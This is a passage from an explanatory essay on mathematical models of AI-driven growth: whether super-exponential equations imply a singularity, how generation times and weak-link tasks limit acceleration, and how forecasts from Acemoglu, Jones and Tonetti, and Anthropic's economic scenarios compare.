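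The 1960 population curve is just as flexible. Its formula divides by the time left until the singularity, raised to the power 0.99. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an adjustable version of the curve, the fit is still reasonably good if the power rises modestly to 1.17 and the singularity moves more than seventy years later, to around 2100.

The slowdown since the 1960s is a more serious problem for these forecasts. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year. *Models of the World human population growth* (2009) puts the peak at about 3 billion people, a total reached around 1960, while Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* puts it at about 1970. If population follows a hyperbola, the time left until it becomes infinite is 1/g years, where g is the annual growth rate, and this must fall by one year every year. When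 growth slows enough that the time left increases, as it would from 48 years at 2.1% to 100 years at 1%, the population is no longer following the hyperbola.

This shows up much later in the size of the population than in its growth rate. The 1960 curve gives about 4.7 billion people for 1987, but the actual population was about 5 billion. That year, Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to *End of the world in 2026?*, the population fell below the curve only around 2000. For about thirty years after growth had begun to slow, checking population size alone would have seemed to support the forecast.

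A forecaster who fits only recent data may find no singularity. *The Insecure Future of the World Economic Growth* (2015) extends a curve fitted to modern growth rates and projects that world output in 2100 will be 9.4 times its 2014 level, an average growth rate of about 2.6% a year.

The long acceleration and the steady growth that followed do not contradict each other. Davidson points out in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that one model can produce both, depending on whether higher output still raises the population. But anyone who extends the older curve to a date in this century assumes that something restores that link. The date depends on when that happens, and the historical data contain no information about the timing.

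### Faster than exponential but never infinite

The equation Ȧ = kA^r makes super-exponential growth and a singularity look inseparable, because every r above one produces both. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the power law. He considers any rule of the form Ȧ = f(A), as long as f is always positive. Since A rises at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from today's level to infinity gives

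t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, the model has a singularity at t*. If it diverges, A does not reach infinity in finite time. For the power law with positive s, the integral equals 1/(s·g), as before.

In the model Ȧ = kA log A, the growth rate is k log A, which rises without limit as A grows, so growth is super-exponential. The time needed to reach a given A is the integral of 1/(kA log A). Substituting u = log A turns this into the integral of 1/(ku), which is (log u)/k. This has no upper limit, so the model has no singularity in finite time. Log A grows exponentially, so A grows doubly exponentially.

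We can infer little about how fast a model grows from whether it has a singularity. Suppose A starts at 10 and initially grows at 2% a year. Under the A log A rule, the growth rate doubles every 80 years, reaching 4% when A is 100 and 8% when A is 10,000. Under the power law with s = 0.1 and the same starting rate, A becomes infinite after 500 years. After 320 years, A grows at 32% a year under the A log A rule but only 5.6% under the power law. The power law has the lower growth rate until about year 493.

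Ord suggests one way A log A could arise. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to log A because they learn a little from each other, their total output is proportional to A log A. He concedes that this is a narrow case in continuous equations, and that harder ideas or duplicated effort could easily remove it.

According to Ord, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured the same equation because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. His economic forecast avoided infinity but was still inaccurate. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the American economy could grow by more than 3.5% a year without inflation, and that long-run growth would continue at a double exponential rate. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post from the American think tank FAI, compares this with growth from 2002 to 2024, which exceeded 3.5% only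 in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

Kurzweil's explanation is that GDP leaves out most of the value of free digital products. Even if that is true, it doesn't support his forecast of GDP growth, because counting value outside GDP changes the quantity being forecast.

### Why the generation time matters

In a differential equation, each improvement starts producing the next one immediately, but in AI research, a better system first has to design, train and test its successor. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time", and his central result is that whether a singularity occurs depends on how quickly the generation time shrinks.

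If every generation takes a year, only finitely many generations can occur before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is always finite, however strong the feedback. For example, the rule f(A) = A² gives a hyperbola in continuous time but only doubly exponential growth in yearly steps. The same reasoning rules out a singularity if the generation time can shrink but not below some positive minimum.

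Li and colleagues find that this also holds when progress is continuous instead of happening in steps. In the version they study, research uses the AI that existed a fixed time earlier, and any delay, however short, prevents A from becoming infinite. Over any interval as long as the delay, progress depends only on the levels A reached in the previous interval. Those levels are finite, so the new ones must be finite too.

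For generation times that vary, let Tₙ be the length of generation n and ΔAₙ the gain it produces. Ord proves that A has a singularity if and only if

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite sum, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … has an infinite sum.

The finite sum allows infinitely many generations to finish before a fixed date, and the infinite sum ensures that their gains raise A above every level. Meeting one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other.

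Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite, so they do not allow a singularity. Times of 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to about 1.64. If these are years, infinitely many generations fit into less than 20 months, and A becomes infinite within that time even if each generation adds only one unit to it.

Ord contrasts two extreme cases. In the first, generation n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, generation n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. Only the second case has a singularity, because only its generation times have a finite sum. If both start at A = 1, then after four generations, a little over two years, A has 620 digits in the first case and is about 3 in the second. The second case reaches its singularity after about 101 years. For any practical purpose the first case is far more explosive, so a model without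 a singularity can still predict very fast progress.

Generation time is also easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose A rises from 2 to 4, then to 16, 256 and 65,536, and each generation takes one year. These generations contain one, two, four and eight doublings, so the average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5. If the pattern continues, the doubling time approaches zero, but A is finite at every date because each generation still takes a year. A shrinking doubling time is therefore evidence of super-exponential growth but not of a singularity.

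Super-exponential growth always leads to a singularity in power-law equations, but a minimum time for each generation prevents this.

### Solomonoff's doublings with a floor

Ord recounts a simple case that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and AI takes over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The doublings take 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, which add up to 4, so computing speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4.

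Now suppose no doubling can take less than three months, because factories need time to produce new chips. The first four doublings are unaffected and finish after 3.75 years. The fifth takes three months and finishes exactly at the end of year 4. Computers are then 32 times as fast as at the start, and from then on their speed rises 16-fold each year. Other floors give very different results:

| Shortest possible doubling | Doublings completed by the end of year 4 | Years to a thousandfold rise (10 doublings) | Years to a millionfold rise (20 doublings) |
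|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | Infinitely many | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| One month | 6 | 4.29 | 5.13 |
| Three months | 5 | 5.25 | 7.75 |
| One year | 3 | 11 | 21 |

Any minimum generation time above zero removes the singularity, but a minimum of one month delays the thousandfold rise by less than four months, while a minimum of one year delays it by seven years. A forecaster who wants to predict when a particular level will be reached therefore needs an estimate of the minimum, because knowing only that it is above zero is of little use.

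The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that a model can have a singularity without speed rising exponentially. In his version, computers of generation n finish their work in a time inversely proportional to their speed. The times have a finite sum, and the model has a singularity, if speed rises with the square of n, but not if it rises in proportion to n. Moravec did not expect a singularity to occur. Kendiukhov reports that he considered the assumptions behind it too optimistic.

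Ord gives reasons to expect a floor on loop times in practice. Some loops may take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software that directs its own work. But such a loop covers only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so its gains would probably run out unless the underlying model also improved. Improving the model through training takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. AI could shorten all of these loops, but each probably has some minimum time.

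If each generation improves A by a constant percentage, Ord expects growth to pass through several phases. Growth is exponential at first, at human speed. As AI takes over the research, generation times fall and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again, at machine speed, until it levels off as A approaches some ceiling. A super-exponential equation could describe the second phase well and still be wrong about the later ones.

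### Refutation or the end of an approximation

Davidson lists infinite output among the objections to models of explosive growth. The objection is that if a model implies something impossible, one of its assumptions must be false. This is logically correct, and if A cannot be infinite, it refutes the claim that the equation holds all the way to the singularity.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes a broader objection, which would apply even if every model had a finite output. He accepts that rapid growth may occur for a time but doubts that it would last long enough to leave human intelligence far behind. He gives the example of world population, which grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century but which the United Nations projected in 2019 would level off at about 11 billion by 2100. He asks for strong evidence that AI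 would sustain rapid growth over many orders of magnitude.

Most of the modellers don't claim that the equation holds all the way to infinity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes A will really become infinite, and compares the equation with exponential growth, which describes the early spread of many things that later level off. Chan and colleagues, whose estimates Li and colleagues use, interpret infinite progress as the point where their model breaks down. Johansen and Sornette, whom Kendiukhov quotes, treat a singularity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, as when water freezes.

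On this reading the model is consistent, but the modeller has to say where the approximation ends. The date of the singularity is only the latest date by which the equation must fail. It can fail much earlier, while the quantity it predicts is still at an ordinary level. The growth rate of world population, for example, fell below the 1960 curve when the population was between 3 and 4 billion, more than fifty years before the predicted date.

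Kendiukhov's own model shows how hard it can be to check the approximation in advance. He assumes that computing power doubles every 18 months and that human intelligence is 100 times the current level of AI. After about ten years, AI matches humans and replaces its human engineers. Its growth then becomes hyperbolic, and it reaches infinity 2.2 years later. Kendiukhov points out that today's exponential trends are fully consistent with this. He also acknowledges that they would be equally consistent with an A log A rule after the handover, which would produce no singularity. Comparing the model with these trends therefore cannot test the part that produces the infinity.

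An infinity can also be a harmless result of the chosen scale, as in the invented model with a ceiling on ability. Ord gives the example of mean time between failures, which becomes infinite if a system becomes perfectly reliable, while its percentage of correct answers only reaches 100. Similarly, an infinite time horizon on METR's measure would mean that an AI model never failed at the kind of tasks METR tests, but the model could still be worse than people at other things. Taking logarithms does not remove a singularity, though, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

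### How far to trust the dates

Someone who treats the infinity as a refutation should give no weight to the date of the singularity, or to other dates that depend on the equation holding close to it. Earlier dates may still be valid. In Solomonoff's example, the forecast for a 16-fold rise is 3.75 years with or without the three-month floor.

Someone who treats the equation as an approximation can also use such earlier dates, but only up to the level at which some limit takes effect. A hyperbolic curve may not reach that level until very late. Thorstad reports that in a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, AI doubles in intelligence after 7.5 months, is a thousand times as intelligent within 17.9 months and becomes infinitely intelligent at 18 months. If a limit takes effect at a hundred times the starting level, the date for a thousandfold rise is no better supported than the date for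 infinity.

Uncertainty about s makes even the early dates less precise. Suppose growth is 2% a year and s is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The median wait for the singularity is then 100 years, with a one in ten chance that the wait exceeds 500. The average wait is infinite, because the wait grows without limit as s approaches zero. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for their model, in which improvements arrive at random times. A forecaster who reports an average date in such a case has cut off the longest waits somewhere.

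Waiting for more data is of limited help in predicting a singularity. Li and colleagues find that even if a forecaster knows every parameter, the uncertainty about the remaining time stays a constant proportion of that time right up to the singularity. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited range can establish that a singularity lies ahead, because the blow-up integral depends on how f(A) behaves at levels A has not yet reached.

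Li and colleagues also calculate how many improvements an observer would need to see to distinguish an accelerating pace of research from a constant one. If s = 0.39 and each improvement raises A by 10%, their approximate formula gives about 30 improvements for a 5% risk of error in either direction. By then A would have grown about 17-fold, and roughly two-thirds of the expected time to the singularity would have passed. This assumes the observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows both the initial pace and the size of the acceleration to look for. Real observers have only papers, experiments and model releases, so they would need longer.

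## Why do economic models disagree so widely on how much AI will raise growth?

Forecasts that stay far from any singularity also differ widely. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over the next decade. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a scenario in which the US economy is growing by 15% a year by 2030. Davidson, like Erdil and Besiroglu, makes a case for growth above 30% a year this century. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much work AI does, how soon, and whether it also does research. A smaller part comes from conflicting estimates of the same quantities, which cannot all be right.

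### Acemoglu's multiplication

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on it with one multiplication:

TFP gain ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saved

Acemoglu's estimate rests on Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978. By this theorem, if a task accounts for 5% of all spending and its cost falls by 10%, the economy can produce about 0.5% more from the same inputs. Acemoglu put the share affected by AI at about 4.6% and the average cost saving at about 14%, which gives a gain of roughly 0.66% over ten years. The share is low because he counted only tasks that AI could do and that firms would find worth automating within the decade.

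The formula gives a one-off rise in the level of productivity. Growth is slightly higher while AI spreads, and returns to its old rate once AI has taken over its share of the tasks. Acceleration would need feedback, such as extra output paying for more research, but neither number on the right-hand side of the formula depends on output. Even if the same saving applied to the whole economy, the result would still be a one-off productivity rise of 14%, adding about 1.3 percentage points to annual growth for ten years and nothing afterwards.

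Leaving out feedback may be harmless over a single decade, so Acemoglu's use of the method is consistent. But his low estimate is not evidence against acceleration, because the method rules out acceleration by assumption.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year over the next decade, at least seven times Acemoglu's estimate.

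### How much one improved task can do

Hulten's theorem holds for small changes. When AI improves a task enormously, the effect on total output depends on how easily that task can replace others. Suppose an economy has two equally weighted tasks with outputs y₁ and y₂, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between them. Total output is

Y = (½·y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Both tasks start at 1, so Y is 1. AI then makes the first task 100 times as productive. With σ = 0.5 the inner exponents are −1, and Y = 1/(½ × 1/100 + ½ × 1), or 1.98. With σ = 1 the formula becomes √(y₁ × y₂), which gives 10. With σ = 2 the inner exponents are ½, and Y = (½ × 10 + ½ × 1)², or about 30.

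These figures assume that the number of workers on each task doesn't change. If workers can move between tasks, output rises further, except when σ = 1. They move to the unimproved task when σ is below 1, because that task limits total output, and to the improved task when σ is above 1.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Rise in output, workers stay | Rise in output, workers can move | Limit if the first task became infinitely productive and workers can move |
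|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 3.3-fold | 4-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | 10-fold | None |
| 2 | 30-fold | 50-fold | None |

By contrast, if workers stay where they are, a 10% improvement raises output by 4.8% to 4.9% whether the elasticity is 0.5, 1 or 2. Acemoglu can therefore leave the elasticity out, but anyone forecasting a transformation of the economy has to choose a value for it.

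### Full automation and the case for 30%

In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a model of this kind, with a range of tasks, to study AI. The modeller sets how fast AI raises the share of tasks that machines do, while the productivity of people and machines at each task stays constant. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary, the remaining human tasks may hold back growth, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

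To see why full automation matters so much, suppose that machines do all the work of producing goods. Output is then Y = A × K, where K is the stock of machines and A is technology. If society invests a share s of its output in more machines, and we ignore wear and tear, K grows at a rate of s × A. Better technology now makes the economy grow faster for good. If machines also do the research, K takes the place of L in Jones's equation from the first section:

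Ȧ/A = δ K^λ A^(−β)

More machines produce better technology, and better technology makes the stock of machines grow faster. The growth rate of technology, A, eventually becomes proportional to A itself, so A grows hyperbolically and reaches a singularity. If ideas get harder to find more quickly (a larger β), the singularity comes later but still happens. Trammell and Korinek find only a modest speed-up at a return to research of one third because their calculation still requires people to produce goods.

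Davidson's argument has the same structure, with extra output paying for AI workers who do research. In the model of Erdil and Besiroglu, growth can pass 30% even without research:

growth rate = s × b

where b is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines and AI workers, again ignoring wear and tear. Their cost threshold, given in the first section, implies that b falls as AI workers get more expensive, in proportion to their cost raised to the power 0.7. With a saving rate of 20%, b is $1.50 and growth is 30% at their estimate of $15,000 per AI worker. At ten times that cost, b is about $0.30 and growth is 6%. Growth is steady in both cases.

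Both arguments assume AI that can do all or nearly all human work. Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds of explosive growth this century if automation is nearly complete. Someone who gives such automation a 50% chance this century should therefore put the chance of explosive growth by this route at about one in four.

### Weak links

AI will probably take over some tasks long before others. Charles Jones and his co-authors call tasks "weak links" when σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is below one, because the scarcest task then limits total output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

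Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They cite a review of many studies, in which the average estimate of the elasticity between capital and labour is 0.3, and recent work with values of 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates are upper limits for σ because firms also give machines more tasks when machines get cheaper, so capital as a whole replaces labour more easily than one task replaces another.

The two elasticities are easy to confuse. In this model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within any single task, so an author who assumes that AI can replace a worker perfectly and one who sets σ at 0.3 may disagree only about how many tasks AI can do.

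A low σ limits output less than it first appears to. Suppose machines do a share f of the tasks so cheaply that only the remaining human tasks limit output, and all workers move to those tasks. If people are equally productive at every task, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − f))^(1/(1−σ))

| Share of tasks automated | Rise in output, σ = 0.3 | Rise in output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7-fold | 4-fold |
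| 90% | 27-fold | 100-fold |
| 99% | 720-fold | 10,000-fold |

Output stays finite as long as people do any of the tasks, but a finite increase can still be fast. A 27-fold rise over twelve and a half years would mean average growth of 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly call the bottleneck argument relatively weak because massive temporary gains remain possible. Whether weak links keep growth below 30% thus depends heavily on how fast automation proceeds and how cheap the machines become.

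Jones and Tonetti estimate that speed from historical data. TFP in US private business grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, and they calculate that 87% of this growth would have disappeared if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950. Automating a task raises productivity only after the switch, because firms switch when people and machines cost the same. Machines then improve at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do at theirs.

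The share of growth "due to automation" can therefore be zero or 87%, depending on the definition. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, puts it at around half. The underlying data are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period, a measurement they describe as "heroic".

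Jones and Tonetti then let research and automation drive each other. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, incomes become infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. They therefore agree with Davidson about full automation, but unlike him, they give the remaining human tasks a large role in the forecast until then.

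*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between economists and AI researchers largely to the economists' belief in bottlenecks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that growth in Jones's fastest case reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. He disputes the assumed speed of automation, to which the forecast is most sensitive, rather than the equations.

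### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the model behind Anthropic's scenarios. Charles Jones also co-authored this paper, but here σ is 0.5. In the model, AI affects only "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work, which employ 62% of workers. For each scenario, the economists choose the share of tasks that AI can affect, how widely people use it, and how much it raises productivity on each task.

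| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks performed with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
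| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

GDP rises by more than TFP because AI also makes more investment in machines worthwhile. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI. The gain in GDP ranges from 21% to 43%, depending on how readily investors supply that capital.

Research adds very little to AI's effect on growth in the model. AI does not change the share of GDP spent on research, so it raises research spending only by raising GDP, and new ideas do not speed up automation. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than without AI. Korinek and colleagues note that these assumptions rule out any singularity and probably understate AI's effect on innovation.

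Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that presents the scenarios, says the extreme one would probably require AI that improves itself. No equation represents this self-improvement, so the economists put its effects in by hand when they choose how fast the productivity gain on each task rises. The scenarios can therefore show what a given pace of AI progress would do to the economy, but they are not evidence for that pace. Korinek and colleagues say the scenarios are not predictions, and they attach no probabilities to them.

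### Do Anthropic's numbers fit together?

Anthropic gives both the level of US GDP in 2030 and the gain over an economy without AI. Dividing the level by the gain should give the same baseline in every scenario.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030 (2025 prices) | Gain over no AI | Implied GDP without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% | $33.56 trillion |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% | $33.52 trillion |
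| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% | $33.53 trillion |

The differences are small enough to come from rounding, so all three scenarios share a baseline of about $33.5 trillion. The technical report's figures are also consistent. The report sets 2024 GDP at 100 and assumes 2% annual growth without AI, reaching 112.7 by 2030. Raising 112.7 by each of the three percentages gives the report's other index values, to within rounding.

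Anthropic states that growth of 15% a year doubles the economy every 4.5 years, but at an ordinary 15% a year, doubling takes almost five. The figures differ mainly because Korinek and colleagues report growth as a change in the natural logarithm of GDP. A doubling is a change of 0.693 on that scale, which takes 4.5 years at 0.154 a year. The equivalent ordinary growth rate is 16.6%. The model is consistent, but the web page combines a rounded logarithmic rate with a doubling time calculated from the unrounded one. A reader who treats the 15% as an ordinary percentage will wrongly conclude that there is an error.

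The 4.5-year figure is also based on growth staying at its 2030 rate. In the model, the share of tasks that AI affects and the use of AI both follow S-curves that flatten as they approach their ceilings of 62% of tasks and universal use. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because they leave out advances in robotics.

Some of the descriptions are less precise than the equations. Anthropic says the economy grows at twice its normal rate in the substantial scenario. Growth does average about 4% a year from mid-2026 to 2030, but it reaches 5.4% in the final year, which is 2.7 times the normal 2%. The web page also gives a GDP gain of 10% for the typical answers in a survey of the American public, while the technical report gives 8.6%.

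A larger gap appears in the press coverage. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cited the $44 trillion figure at the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in October. According to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, he said that AI would perform almost all knowledge-based tasks in this scenario. In the model, AI can do about 80% of cognitive work by 2030, but people use it for only 60% of that, so it performs just under half. "Almost all" fits the share of AI's work that it does without a human worker, which is 90%.

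### Looking for signs of a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of accelerating growth in economic data. In his model, growth can accelerate without limit if information technology and other inputs easily replace each other (an elasticity of substitution above one). In that case, well before the singularity, productivity growth should speed up, capital's share of income should rise, and information technology should take a growing share of the economy as it gets cheaper. Nordhaus found that capital's share had risen but productivity growth had not sped up, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

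Newer data on computers also fit an elasticity below one. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US private-sector income that goes to owners of information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Chips now hold 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but over the long run the price of computing power has fallen even faster than its supply has grown.

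These tests are better evidence about computers so far than about future AI. In Jones and Tonetti's faster case, growth is stable for decades and then becomes infinite around 2060, so there would have been little sign of the acceleration in the early 2020s. The income share of computers also reflects machines that needed people for most tasks, and it could start to rise if AI comes to do those tasks itself.

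Anthropic's scenarios give more specific values to watch for. Without AI, TFP would grow by 1.0% a year. In the year to 2030, it grows by 1.2% in the modest scenario, 2.3% in the substantial one and 7.3% in the extreme one. Capital's share of income is 40% without AI and reaches 41%, 44% and 55% in the same three scenarios.

### Different premises and real conflicts

The table sets the models side by side.

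| Model | Equation | Work that AI does | Period | Does AI automate research? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Share affected × cost saved | About 4.6% of the economy | Ten years from 2024 | No | Less than 0.1 points a year added to TFP growth |
| Korinek and colleagues | Many tasks, σ = 0.5 | 4%, 12% or 30% of tasks | To 2030 | Only through a larger research budget | GDP growth of 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% |
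| Jones and Tonetti | Many tasks, σ = 0.3, plus research | A rising share, reaching 100% in the faster case | To 2075 | Yes, gradually | Growth of 2.5% by 2075, or infinite income around 2060 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Saving rate × output per dollar of machines and AI workers | All or nearly all | This century | Not required | Growth above 30% |
| Davidson | Production and research that feed each other | All or nearly all | This century | Yes | Growth above 30% |

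Part of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity (TFP), while Anthropic's headline figures are for GDP. Anthropic's modest scenario raises GDP by 1.6% but TFP by only 0.7%, almost the same as Acemoglu's 0.66%, although it reaches that gain by 2030.

Most of the remaining disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much work AI does. We can see this by putting the inputs of Anthropic's extreme scenario into Acemoglu's formula. Labour receives 60% of income, AI performs 30% of labour's tasks, and the gain on each task is 0.8 in logarithms. Multiplying the three gives a TFP gain of about 14%, close to the 13.4% from the full model. So for forecasts a few years ahead, the two methods nearly agree when given the same inputs, and the gap between their published results comes from using different ones. Over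 longer periods the choice of equation matters more, because only some of the models let AI speed up research.

The forecasts of 30% growth conflict with Acemoglu's estimate only if someone expects near-complete automation within the decade it covers. They are also compatible with growth being held back by weak links, the tasks machines can't yet do, because Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links also predicts an explosion once machines can do everything.

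Other disagreements are real conflicts. Acemoglu estimates the same quantity as Aghion and Bunel for roughly the same decade, but their results differ at least sevenfold. One of the estimates must be badly wrong, and better data on which tasks firms automate and how much they save by doing so could show which.

Models also differ in the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, though both values are meant to describe the same feature of the US economy. The choice makes little difference when AI does 4% of tasks, but when it does 90%, output rises 27-fold with an elasticity of 0.3 and 100-fold with 0.5. Each model is consistent with its own value, but an analyst who combined one model's growth up to 2030 with the other's growth after 2030 would first have to pick a single value.

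The models disagree most sharply about the speed of automation. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth passes 15% by 2030, while in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case it is 13% in 2040. The two papers do not contradict each other, because Korinek and colleagues call the Anthropic scenarios illustrations, but anyone who expects the extreme scenario cannot also treat Jones and Tonetti's fastest case as an upper limit. Even the substantial scenario, which raises TFP growth by more than one percentage point by 2030, is incompatible with Acemoglu's estimate.

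## Will automated AI research keep speeding itself up?

Anthropic's extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, but Korinek and colleagues assume that improvement. Models of AI research are meant to derive it from a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Some version of this loop already runs inside AI companies. Whether it can sustain an acceleration with no growth in human researchers or computing power depends on how strongly each step responds to the one before.

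### Why full automation is not enough

When a system turns some of its output into new inputs, there is always feedback, but growth accelerates only if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation, gives the example of a system with 200 units of input that produces 20 units of output and turns a tenth of that output into new inputs, so its inputs grow by 1%. Once inputs have doubled to 400, the system needs 40 units of output to keep growing at 1%. If it produces 80, growth doubles to 2%, but if it produces only 30, growth falls to 0.75%.

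For AI research, the equivalent test uses the return to research from the first section, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. After full automation, progress accelerates only if this return exceeds one.

Automation gives research a one-off boost. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a company's research capacity, once AI can do every research task, as the sum of its human researchers and the AI work its computing power can supply. A company with 1,000 researchers and enough computing power for AI to do the work of 1,000 more would double its capacity. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates a far larger jump. It calculates that if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer could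 run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. Progress would be much faster after such a jump, but it could still slow down from there.

Estimates of the return to research fall on both sides of one. Forethought cites values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.4 for image recognition. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from full automation and, according to Forethought, gives a reasonable range of 0.5 to 2. Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles, Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that better software alone would sustain an acceleration.

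### A threshold of 15%

Those estimates concern research that AI has fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also applies to partial automation:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

Each term is an elasticity. When AI supplies all the research labour, as in L = C × A, the last two terms multiply to one, so only the return to research matters.

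Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, so the ratio is 1. They measure capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and estimate its elasticity with respect to algorithmic efficiency at about 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 ECI points.

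They have almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so they calculate how large it would have to be. One divided by 6.5 is 0.154, so each additional ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

To see how close AI companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 ECI points lower. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain. Compounded over 16 points, that gives an estimate of about 9% per point, well short of 15%. Multiplying the three terms gives a loop strength of about 0.56.

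The result does not depend on the ECI's arbitrary scale. If Epoch AI doubled every score, the response of capability to algorithms would rise to 13, the gain in research per point would halve, and the product would still be 0.56. The fourfold gain and the 16 points may not match, because the gain comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, while the points refer to Opus 4.8.

### Do the inputs fit together?

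Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of algorithmic progress, and the table applies their formula to four of them. The calculations still assume that research effort triples each year and that the response of capability to algorithms is 6.5. The 15% threshold is their result, and the others follow from the formula by arithmetic.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Required gain in research effort per ECI point |
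|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.10 | 7% |

With tenfold progress, the threshold falls below the estimated 9%, and the conclusion changes from "not yet" to "already happening". But a forecaster can't replace only one estimate, because all the terms must use the same definition of algorithmic progress.

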